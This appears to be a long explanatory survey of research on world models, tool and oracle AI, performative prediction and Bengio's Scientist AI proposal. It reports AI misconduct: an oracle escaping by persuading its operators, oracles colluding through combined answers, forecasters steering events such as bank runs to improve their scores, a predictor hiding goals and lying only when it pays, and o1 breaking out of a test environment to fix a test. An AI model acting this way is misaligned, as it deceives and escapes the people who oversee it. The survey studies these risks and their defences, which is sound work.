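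Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A shopping agent, for example, has to understand the login and checkout steps but can be wrong about pages it never uses. For a transition that passes their test, the error is at most 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ), where δ must be below 0.5. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.04 at n = 101 and stays above 0.03 for any n. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a known environment but can't reveal how an unknown one works. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also argues for partial models, in agents that can achieve results useful across many tasks.

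Even an agent that chooses randomly must learn about its world if it fails less than half the time. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, explains that an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. Below that threshold, the agent must favour the better side of any sufficiently lopsided bet. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. If an optimal robot would rather bet on a door opening three times in a row than on it sticking on a single push, the door must open on more than about 68% of pushes.

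The theorem is harder to extend to agents that can't see the full state. Cifuentes does so, but only by defining goals in terms of the true states, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. In the proof, the agent makes its opening bet and then acts at random until it has satisfied the goal. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result may fail if agents are penalized for being slow. It fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the underlying states.

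Nayebi instead proves that if an agent bets well on what it will observe, its memory must distinguish past experiences that call for clearly different bets. For example, a robot that heard a lock click an hour ago must retain some trace of the click if the click affects whether the door will open.

The requirement that every state be reachable from every other also excludes many ordinary situations. The proof relies on the agent being able to return to the same state many times to repeat an action. A farmer can't restore a crop killed by frost, and a doctor can't revive a patient after a fatal error. These theorems therefore don't guarantee that an agent has an accurate model of irreversible events.

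### Causes and counterfactuals

An agent that must cope with changes to its environment needs to know more than one that only faces new goals. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs well under a large enough set of changes to the process that generates its data. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions in 2025, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes.

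A watering robot's world might consist of the soil's moisture and the reading on a gauge. If the robot can predict how both will change after each action, it can plan for any goal in that field. But those predictions don't show whether the moisture affects the reading or the reverse. This matters once somebody moves the gauge indoors, because a robot that relies on the old correlation will water according to a reading that no longer reflects the soil's moisture.

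Even exact transition probabilities don't answer every causal question. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. These figures don't show whether a patient cured by the first would also have recovered with the second. Nayebi proves that, in general, an agent's success at the bets doesn't settle such *counterfactual* questions about what would have happened after a different action.

### The same model can serve any goal

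Richens and colleagues first published their paper as *General agents need world models* and later replaced "need" with "contain". The new title fits better because the proof shows that a capable agent's policy encodes enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent consults a model when it chooses what to do.

They conclude that training for action directly doesn't let developers avoid the difficulty of modelling the world, and that this strengthens the case for building explicit models. A developer could instead conclude that if broad training for action produces an accurate model anyway, there may be no need to train one separately. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it doesn't compare the resources the two methods require.

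The proofs show that a general agent must contain a world model, but they don't show that a system with an accurate model is a general agent. Such a system may plan badly or have no planner at all.

The model also doesn't determine the goal. The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem has no goal of its own, since someone gives it one with each query. A robot built to protect crops and one built to destroy them could use the same frost probabilities, and an engineer who extracted both models perfectly would find no difference between them.

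The engineer would have to study the robots' behaviour to find the difference. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a set of methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour and a model of its environment. Behaviour in one environment is usually consistent with several reward functions. For example, both robots might leave the crops alone on a night without frost. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining the reward function requires knowing the agent's optimal policy in several environments.

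## Arguments over whether a system that only predicts is safe and useful

If a world model doesn't determine a goal, developers might build the model and leave the goals to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He thought a very intelligent machine needn't pursue any goal. The Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of future AI, expected that such a machine would pursue one, and wanted to make sure it was good.

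### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described such a *tool* as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then summarizes the calculation for the user, including likely side effects and alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, and so could replace "execute" with "report".

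Such a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick the user, because neither step includes an instruction to make anything happen. Karnofsky thought this was a large advantage. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from an all-powerful agent above 90%, even if experts had checked its goals, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

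Some of Karnofsky's critics said that a tool AI would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Others said that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security against them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that the phrase "report the best plan" leaves out most of the difficulty. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of each plan, search among far more plans than it can check, and explain the result. The Rubik's Cube shows how hard searching can be even with a perfect model. Anyone can verify a solution by turning the cube, but researchers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves.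 To outdo them, a program would have to do original research.

Explaining the tool's advice is also a problem. A user can't check the billions of positions behind a chess program's advice, or confirm that a proposed DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The tool therefore needs a standard for choosing what to tell the user. Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example of how a plausible standard could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost.

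Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best design, but he argued that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a tool's best plan for a hard task may be to put the AI itself in charge, and a user who followed that plan would turn the tool into an agent.

### Oracles

Other researchers had already studied question-answering systems, which they called *oracles*. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways to control an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky objected that their oracle was an agent trapped in a box that could use its answers to pursue a goal, whereas his tool had no goal.

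*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a worst case in which an oracle gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. One of the paper's designs, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. People could easily undermine this limit by combining answers from several oracles. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the oracles might then jointly compose a dangerous 10-bit message. The paper recommends scoring and shutting down one oracle before starting the next.

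### Competition between tools and agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs even if the tools were safer. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, so they would rather have a car that drives them there. Human approval also limits speed. If a person's checks take up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace.

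Gwern also argued that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. Suppose a component fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A learner given test results at random temperatures needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the threshold to within about a degree, while a learner that chooses each temperature can halve the range every time and needs about ten. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level partly by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. Records of expert behaviour also contain few terrible mistakes, and this kind of gap in coverage limits Dann and colleagues' guarantee.

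In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that developers could get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general-purpose agent. He described a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new services. A bounded task can still require wide knowledge. A translation system, for example, may need knowledge of medicine, law and cookery to translate well, though its task is only to translate the text.

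Drexler expected people to let AI systems make decisions that depend on speed, such as steering a missile or trading shares. He thought leaders would keep making strategic decisions themselves, because they have time to consider them and because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

Drexler also proposed a way to keep an AI adviser from manipulating its user. Suppose a plan would be worth 100 if the user adopted it. An honest description gives it a 50% chance of adoption, and an exaggerated one gives it 90%. If developers reward the adviser for results, exaggeration raises its expected score from 50 to 90. If they instead reward it for the plan's value given that the user adopts it, both descriptions score 100, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warned that market competition could still favour seductive advisers over honest ones.

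Current systems support part of each position. Language models acquired broad knowledge in pretraining, without acting on the world or choosing what to read, so Karnofsky was right that general ability doesn't require an agent. Gwern's argument about learning was too strong if it meant that a predictor trained on fixed data would remain weak. However, post-training with task rewards has made these models more capable, as Gwern's argument would suggest.

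Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Companies sell agents that write and run code, search the web and work for long periods without approval at each step. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the companies build agents because their users want them. It also describes OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

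Karnofsky's description of a program with a readable list of scored options doesn't fit neural networks well, because nobody can find a line of code in them that ranks the plans. Programmers can still separate reporting from acting in the *scaffold*, the ordinary code around the model, which can either run a command the model has written or show it to a person first. General models that translate, program and answer medical questions have largely replaced Drexler's separate services, although companies often deploy these general models in limited roles.

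### How a forecast can change the outcome

A system that only publishes forecasts can still affect the world. A forecast is *performative* if its release changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which can make default more likely. A poor prognosis can likewise fulfil itself if it leads doctors to withhold treatment. Other forecasts make themselves less accurate, as when an app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers fill it.

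The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting is impossible because published forecasts change the events they predict. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), explains the answer given in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, independently, by Herbert Simon. Let R(p) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point*. If R is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left side of a square to the right, so it must touch the diagonal, where R(p) = p. This means at least one correct public forecast exists.

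If an event's probability does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a hypothetical government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an epidemic wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. No forecast can then be accurate, because the wave comes only when its forecast chance is 50% or lower.

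When there are several fixed points (forecasts that are correct once people have reacted to them), rewarding accuracy may favour the one with the worst outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simple version, a forecast of 5% keeps everyone calm and the true risk stays at 5%, while a forecast of 99% causes a panic and raises the risk to 99%. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and only 0.0099 for the 99% forecast.

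| Published forecast | True risk after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |

Both forecasts are calibrated, but the one that ruins the bank by causing a run has about a fifth of the other's error. A system rewarded for accuracy on what actually happens would therefore score better by causing the run, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning banks.

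Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the improvement from a new model into *learning* and *steering*. Learning means fitting the world as it is under the current forecast, and steering means changing the world so that the new model has less error. If the newspaper currently publishes 5%, a forecast of 99% has an expected squared error of about 0.931 in the existing world. Publishing the new forecast changes the world and removes about 0.921 of that error, so all of its advantage over the 5% forecast comes from steering.

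The best-scoring forecast can be incorrect. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version, the true risk after a forecast p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so the correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 100% that a run will happen raises the true risk to 94.6%, so the AI overstates a danger that it has largely created, yet the expected error is only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast.

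Weaker influence causes smaller distortions. Suppose the true risk is 20% plus a fifth of the published forecast. The only correct forecast is 25%, but a forecaster minimises its expected squared error by publishing about 17%, which makes the true risk about 23%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct unless it is 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. They could design scores that made the error as small as they liked for yes-or-no events, provided the forecast's influence was limited, but they proved that this is impossible for three or more outcomes.

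These results apply to a forecaster that pursues accuracy as a goal, and a model trained with accuracy as its score may never do that. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also studies only what a score rewards.

### Removing the reward for influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. Otherwise, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off before reading its answer. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the bank example, it would predict 5%, because a hidden forecast of 99% can't start a panic.

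They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If the prediction was public, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A public prediction would have been correct only if it had been 10.5.

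Whether this matters depends on the question. A health ministry may want to know how an epidemic will develop if it does nothing, but a driver wants to know how busy the road will be after everyone has seen the forecast. The method also requires an automatic way to check answers, and it can fail if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world that the second had influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the oracle's internal planning model, so people don't have to give up any real answers.

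Another remedy is to train only on data the model can't have affected, like last year's sales in the crop-cover example. Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on a strict form of this rule, called *consequence-invariance*. But the data are no longer independent of the model once developers retrain it on events that followed its earlier forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data that its release produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data that its own release produces, as the 99% forecast does in the simple bank example. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, β how strongly the training signal responds to that shift,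 and γ how sharply the error rises away from the best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if this number is below 1.

Retraining can lead to a bad outcome even though it doesn't select for the outcome that is easiest to predict. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, suppose the newspaper always publishes the risk that resulted from its previous forecast. Its forecasts gradually fall to 10% if it starts at 59%, but rise to 90% if it starts at 61%. Checking calibration after release wouldn't reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts that pass a demanding calibration test on the data they produce are performatively stable, but a stable forecast can still be disastrous.

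A forecaster can be stable even if its forecasts are always wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to random mixtures of models. In the epidemic example, a forecaster could choose at random between 49% and 51%. A wave would follow half the time, and no single forecast would fit the pooled data much better. Yet a wave would come every time the forecast was 49% and never when it was 51%.

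Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts. In the epidemic example, the correct forecast is that a wave will occur if there is no distancing and won't occur if there is. Publishing this forecast can change what the government does, but not whether either statement is true. The method works only if the conditions include every route by which the forecast affects the outcome.

Conditional forecasts can still give a forecaster a reason to lie, because people usually observe only the result of the option they choose. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients, treatment B cures 5%, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to A and has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecaster that falsely claims A never works leads the doctor to B, where its honest forecast of 5% has an expected squared error of only 0.0475, because B's results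 are easier to predict. Drexler's honest adviser could have the same fault if developers judged its forecasts only by the results of the chosen options.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that competition between predictors can remove this incentive. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. If two equally informed predictors agree about treatment B, steering the doctor towards B makes both more accurate by the same amount, so neither's score changes. In a toy experiment, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes even when the environment encouraged it. When models already influenced outcomes, this training stopped them faster than removing the reward for it did.

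Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't guarantee correct performative forecasts in general. One of their solutions penalizes only the gap between the forecast p and the true probability q, not the unpredictability of the event itself. For example, two similar banks might respond independently to the same forecast. If Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, the average of (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂) is (p − q)². Both correct bank forecasts then have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by causing a run but also gains nothing by preventing one.

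### The dark room problem

Neuroscientists have debated a similar problem with Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that animals perceive and act in ways that keep surprise low. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability the animal's model gave that observation. Critics asked why animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen.

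Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what an animal already expects, and that evolution has given it expectations suited to its way of life. If an animal's model gives being fed a probability of 99%, being fed has a surprise of about 0.01 and being hungry has a surprise of about 4.6. An animal in a dark room without food soon gets hungry, which is very surprising under its model, so it leaves.

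The reply works because the expectation acts as a preference. Minimizing −ln p is the same as maximizing a reward of ln p, so an animal that firmly expects food behaves as if it wants food. The expectation must also resist evidence, because an ordinary forecaster that went hungry for a month would learn to expect hunger, and the dark room would stop surprising it. Developers who build fixed expectations into a machine to make it act usefully have therefore given it a reward function in another form. A weather model trained on old records avoids the dark room problem because it doesn't choose what it observes.

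### Language models as simulators

Language models complicate Karnofsky's distinction because much of the text they learn to predict comes from agents. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to a physics simulation, whose laws have no goals but can describe a world containing creatures that do. In the same way, a model can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter without sharing the writer's aims, though the most accurate continuation of the swindler's letter may include lies.

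Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated this view in *Role play with large language models* (2023) with a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and keeps it throughout the game. If a user repeatedly regenerates a model's final answer, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. This suggests that the model hadn't settled on an object and was playing the part of someone who had.

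A predictor with no goals can still produce an agent's behaviour. If a scaffold runs the commands in a predicted story about a computer criminal, the commands do real damage even if the model has no aim of causing it. A more accurate model would imitate the criminal more competently. The view that models simulate characters fits pretrained models best, because post-training makes some characters much more likely than others and may also give the model more stable aims.

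### Getting useful work from predictions

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined how people might use such a model safely. The user gives the model evidence about a situation, and the model predicts what text would appear in it. For example, a user might provide the title page of a paper by an excellent safety researcher and ask for the rest. The model only has to predict what someone who had solved the research problem would write, without having the goal of solving it.

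The main danger they identify is that the model may predict text written by a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Suppose the model assigns a 5% probability to an AI having written a paper, and estimates that an AI would solve the paper's problem half the time and a human author one time in ten. If the prompt says that the paper contains a solution, the probability of an AI author rises to 21%. If human authors would solve the problem only once in a thousand attempts, it rises to 96%. The most valuable requests are therefore the most likely to produce an AI's work, and an accurate prediction might include anything harmful that the AI would have hidden in the paper.

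Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompting a predictive model for work that humans could plausibly have done in the near future or in a world where advanced AI is unlikely. For instance, the prompt could describe a world that stopped developing AI. This only works if the model treats the description as real. If a strange prompt looks more like fiction or a test, the model may predict something other than careful research.

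### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

Elon Musk has proposed making the search for truth an AI's goal. In a 2023 television interview, he said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. He founded the AI company xAI that year with the stated aim of understanding the universe's true nature.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is rarely good for the flies. He argued that an AI that found humans interesting might keep only a few of them, or experiment on them. He also argued that developers don't know how to give an AI precisely this goal. If they learned how, he thought it would be wiser to make the AI follow human instructions so that they could correct their mistakes.

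Unlike Karnofsky's tool, the AI Musk proposes would pursue knowledge as a goal. A curious agent values an experiment by how much it would reduce the agent's uncertainty, and it takes the people affected into account only if its other goals protect them. If it controlled an orchard's heaters, it might let the trees freeze to learn how much cold they can survive.

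## Scientist AI, a proposal to train only for accuracy

Yoshua Bengio's research group wants to build something close to Karnofsky's tool, using a neural network trained in a way that does not lead it to acquire goals. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposed an AI designed to understand the world without acting in it, which could monitor other AI systems that do act. In June 2025 he launched LawZero in Montreal to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that such a system would be safe.

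Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about *implicit agency*, which is goal-directed behaviour that a trained model's designers did not specify. They think both stages of language-model training can cause it. A model that learns to imitate people in pretraining may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. In post-training, developers reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them, which teaches the model to influence people.

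*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want a system with a lot of intelligence, few means to act and no goals. By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A frost forecaster trained on the ordinary logarithmic score has no such preference. If its developers counted the score double on nights with frost, however, it would score best by forecasting a 46% chance of frost when the true chance was 30%.

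### Facts and records of who said what

The first step, which the group calls *contextualization*, is to rewrite the training data. An automated process marks each record as either a fact or a communication act. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as facts. The process rewrites everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain website claimed this in 2025.

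If someone filled the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect a model trained on the rewritten data to learn more about the people making the claims, without necessarily treating the claims as true.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a compound a 20% chance of being toxic. A chemist has a 90% chance of reporting that it is toxic if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. After one such report, the probability that it is toxic rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The same report from a second, independent chemist raises it to about 95%. If a thousand websites instead automatically copy the first report, the probability stays at about 69%, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true.

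The rewriting also lets people ask separately what a chemist would write about the compound and whether the compound is toxic. Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the second question reveals what the AI believes, rather than what a person would say.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component is the *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Predictor assigns a 5% probability to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

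The Predictor's training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from assigning starting probabilities to a broad range of possible explanations of the world and updating them on the data. Explanations with shorter descriptions start with higher probabilities. The training error is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it reports these probabilities without regard to the effects of its answers, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

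An *Explainer*, another trained model, suggests hidden causes that could help answer a question. For example, a chemist might have written that a compound is toxic because it is, or because the chemist works for a competitor. Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of the claim among the possible causes. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether claims are true even in subjects where the data contain few direct measurements.

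The Predictor estimates the probability of each cause the Explainer suggests, and of the original statement given that cause, and the system averages the results. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer may produce misleading arguments as long as the Predictor judges them neutrally. The method works best if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other. If they aren't, the answer can depend on which causes the Explainer suggests.

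### Following one question

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The training data might include a forum post claiming that the recipe works, rewritten as a record that the claim was made. The Explainer might generate the hypothesis that success depends on whether step Y gives a pure product. Suppose the Predictor assigns a 60% probability to a pure product, and estimates that the recipe works 85% of the time with one and 10% of the time without one. The overall probability of success is then 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 55%, the figure in LawZero's example.

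The user doesn't see this answer yet. The scaffold around the Predictor first checks how likely a harmful outcome is if it releases the 55% figure and if it releases nothing. LawZero puts the first probability at 30%, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the scaffold withholds the answer and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

The rule compares the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds from about −4.6 to −0.8. The scaffold withholds any answer that raises them by at least a threshold the designers choose. On this scale, an increase from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as an increase from a third to a half, so the rule can block an answer that makes a rare disaster more likely, even if the disaster remains rare.

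The comparison assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice. That may be false when a doctor needs the right dose of an antidote, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. Small increases in risk can also add up. If each answer could raise the log-odds by 0.01, a thousand answers could turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The safety argument therefore has to assume that the rule would keep the total risk low even with a perfect Predictor.

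### Where usefulness enters

The training target rewards accuracy, whether or not an answer is helpful. A perfect Predictor would be as accurate about the weather over an empty ocean as about a child's illness. The system becomes useful because people choose which questions to ask, which outcomes count as harmful and what the scaffold does with the answers. The toxin forecast could help a poisons laboratory as much as a murderer, and whether either of them gets it depends on the harm criteria and the scaffold.

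Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough for their purposes, because only the scaffold and the safety analysis use it and the Predictor isn't trained to pursue it.

People's priorities also affect which questions are used in training. The design reserves a minimum share of training for questions about harm. This doesn't change the correct answers, but it can make an imperfect Predictor more accurate about harm and less accurate about something else. Choosing a scoring rule for frost forecasts involved a similar trade-off.

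### Training without regard to consequences

*Consequence-invariance* is the requirement that no training signal depend on the effects of releasing the model's outputs. LawZero compares a model trained without this requirement to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil. Scoring the forecast after the match would reward the player for playing badly, and scoring forecasts only against records of past matches would remove that incentive.

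Under the requirement, developers may not reward the Predictor for effects that anyone merely expects or wants, or choose between saved versions of it by how they performed after release. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but repeated retraining could then settle on a bad outcome, as in the bank example.

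Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the starting probabilities and differ only by a relabelling, training must treat them alike. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line. If a forecaster publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so the forecaster could steer the marker. A consequence-invariant forecaster must treat left and right as mirror images, so if it forecasts a 70% chance of a step to the right at position −5, it must forecast 30% at +5. It can't steer the marker to +10 from every position, because that would mean pushing it right at both −5 and +5.

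It can still draw the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the mathematical requirement doesn't rule out every kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues also apply the requirement to the training process, not to the finished Predictor, whose errors are unlikely to be perfectly symmetrical. They say the requirement is hard to check from the system's behaviour.

### The safety bound

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a set limit. They consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, such as the system escaping human oversight.

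They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, suppose that at most one in a billion Predictors in any band is dangerous, and that training can multiply this fraction by at most 1,000. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most 10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. These values are invented. Nobody has measured either term for a real system, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

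The proof is short. If the dangerous fraction is no larger than C_bad × R_shell in every band, it can't be larger overall. The hard part is showing that this product is small.

Bengio argues that R_shell is small by comparing dangerous Predictors to winning strategies in the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues make a similar calculation for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, where the Predictor must wrongly approve 100 messages to each user. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

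The 10,000 mistakes may not be independent, because a single flaw, such as failing to recognize gradual manipulation, could cause them all. If one Predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be at least 10⁻⁴. Bengio and colleagues present their figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

Go also shows why C_bad matters. Winning strategies are extremely rare, but programs such as AlphaGo find them because their training rewards winning. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent training from rewarding dangerous behaviour in this way. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, for instance if an internal feature that improves accuracy is also common among them.

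Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones within a narrow band of training error. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling random networks is also unlikely to show whether the claim is true, because almost all of them predict badly and so provide little evidence about the low-error bands where training is supposed to end.

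### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers only harm from a Predictor's own misaligned behaviour, not harm from misuse or honest errors. It also doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor or groups of interacting Predictors. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the data must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method.

According to the announcement of LawZero's paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of hidden goals, but it isn't true of misuse, since more accurate predictions about toxins are also more useful to a poisoner. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict access so that members of the public could ask only factual questions, not how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug.

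### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Some researchers worry that a network trained only to predict could develop an internal process with its own goal. It might answer nearly every question accurately and lie only when a lie would help it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to misjudge harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Training penalizes these errors, and the Explainer's suggested causes may reveal the process's plan. But if the questions where a lie would help are rare, lying about them would hardly affect the average error. The reply then depends on the unproved claim about R_shell, that Predictors with such a process are rare even among those with low error.

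A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it knows when its training doesn't ensure that it will. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records. The model could learn to use "the patient is healthy" to mean either that the patient is healthy or that the records will say so. The two meanings give the same answers unless the records are wrong, which is when the hospital most needs the truth.

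Bengio claims to offer only a partial solution. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that outputs "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, its confident outputs should be right, although it may output "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. A cautious scaffold could then block any action that the Predictor does not confidently rate as safe.

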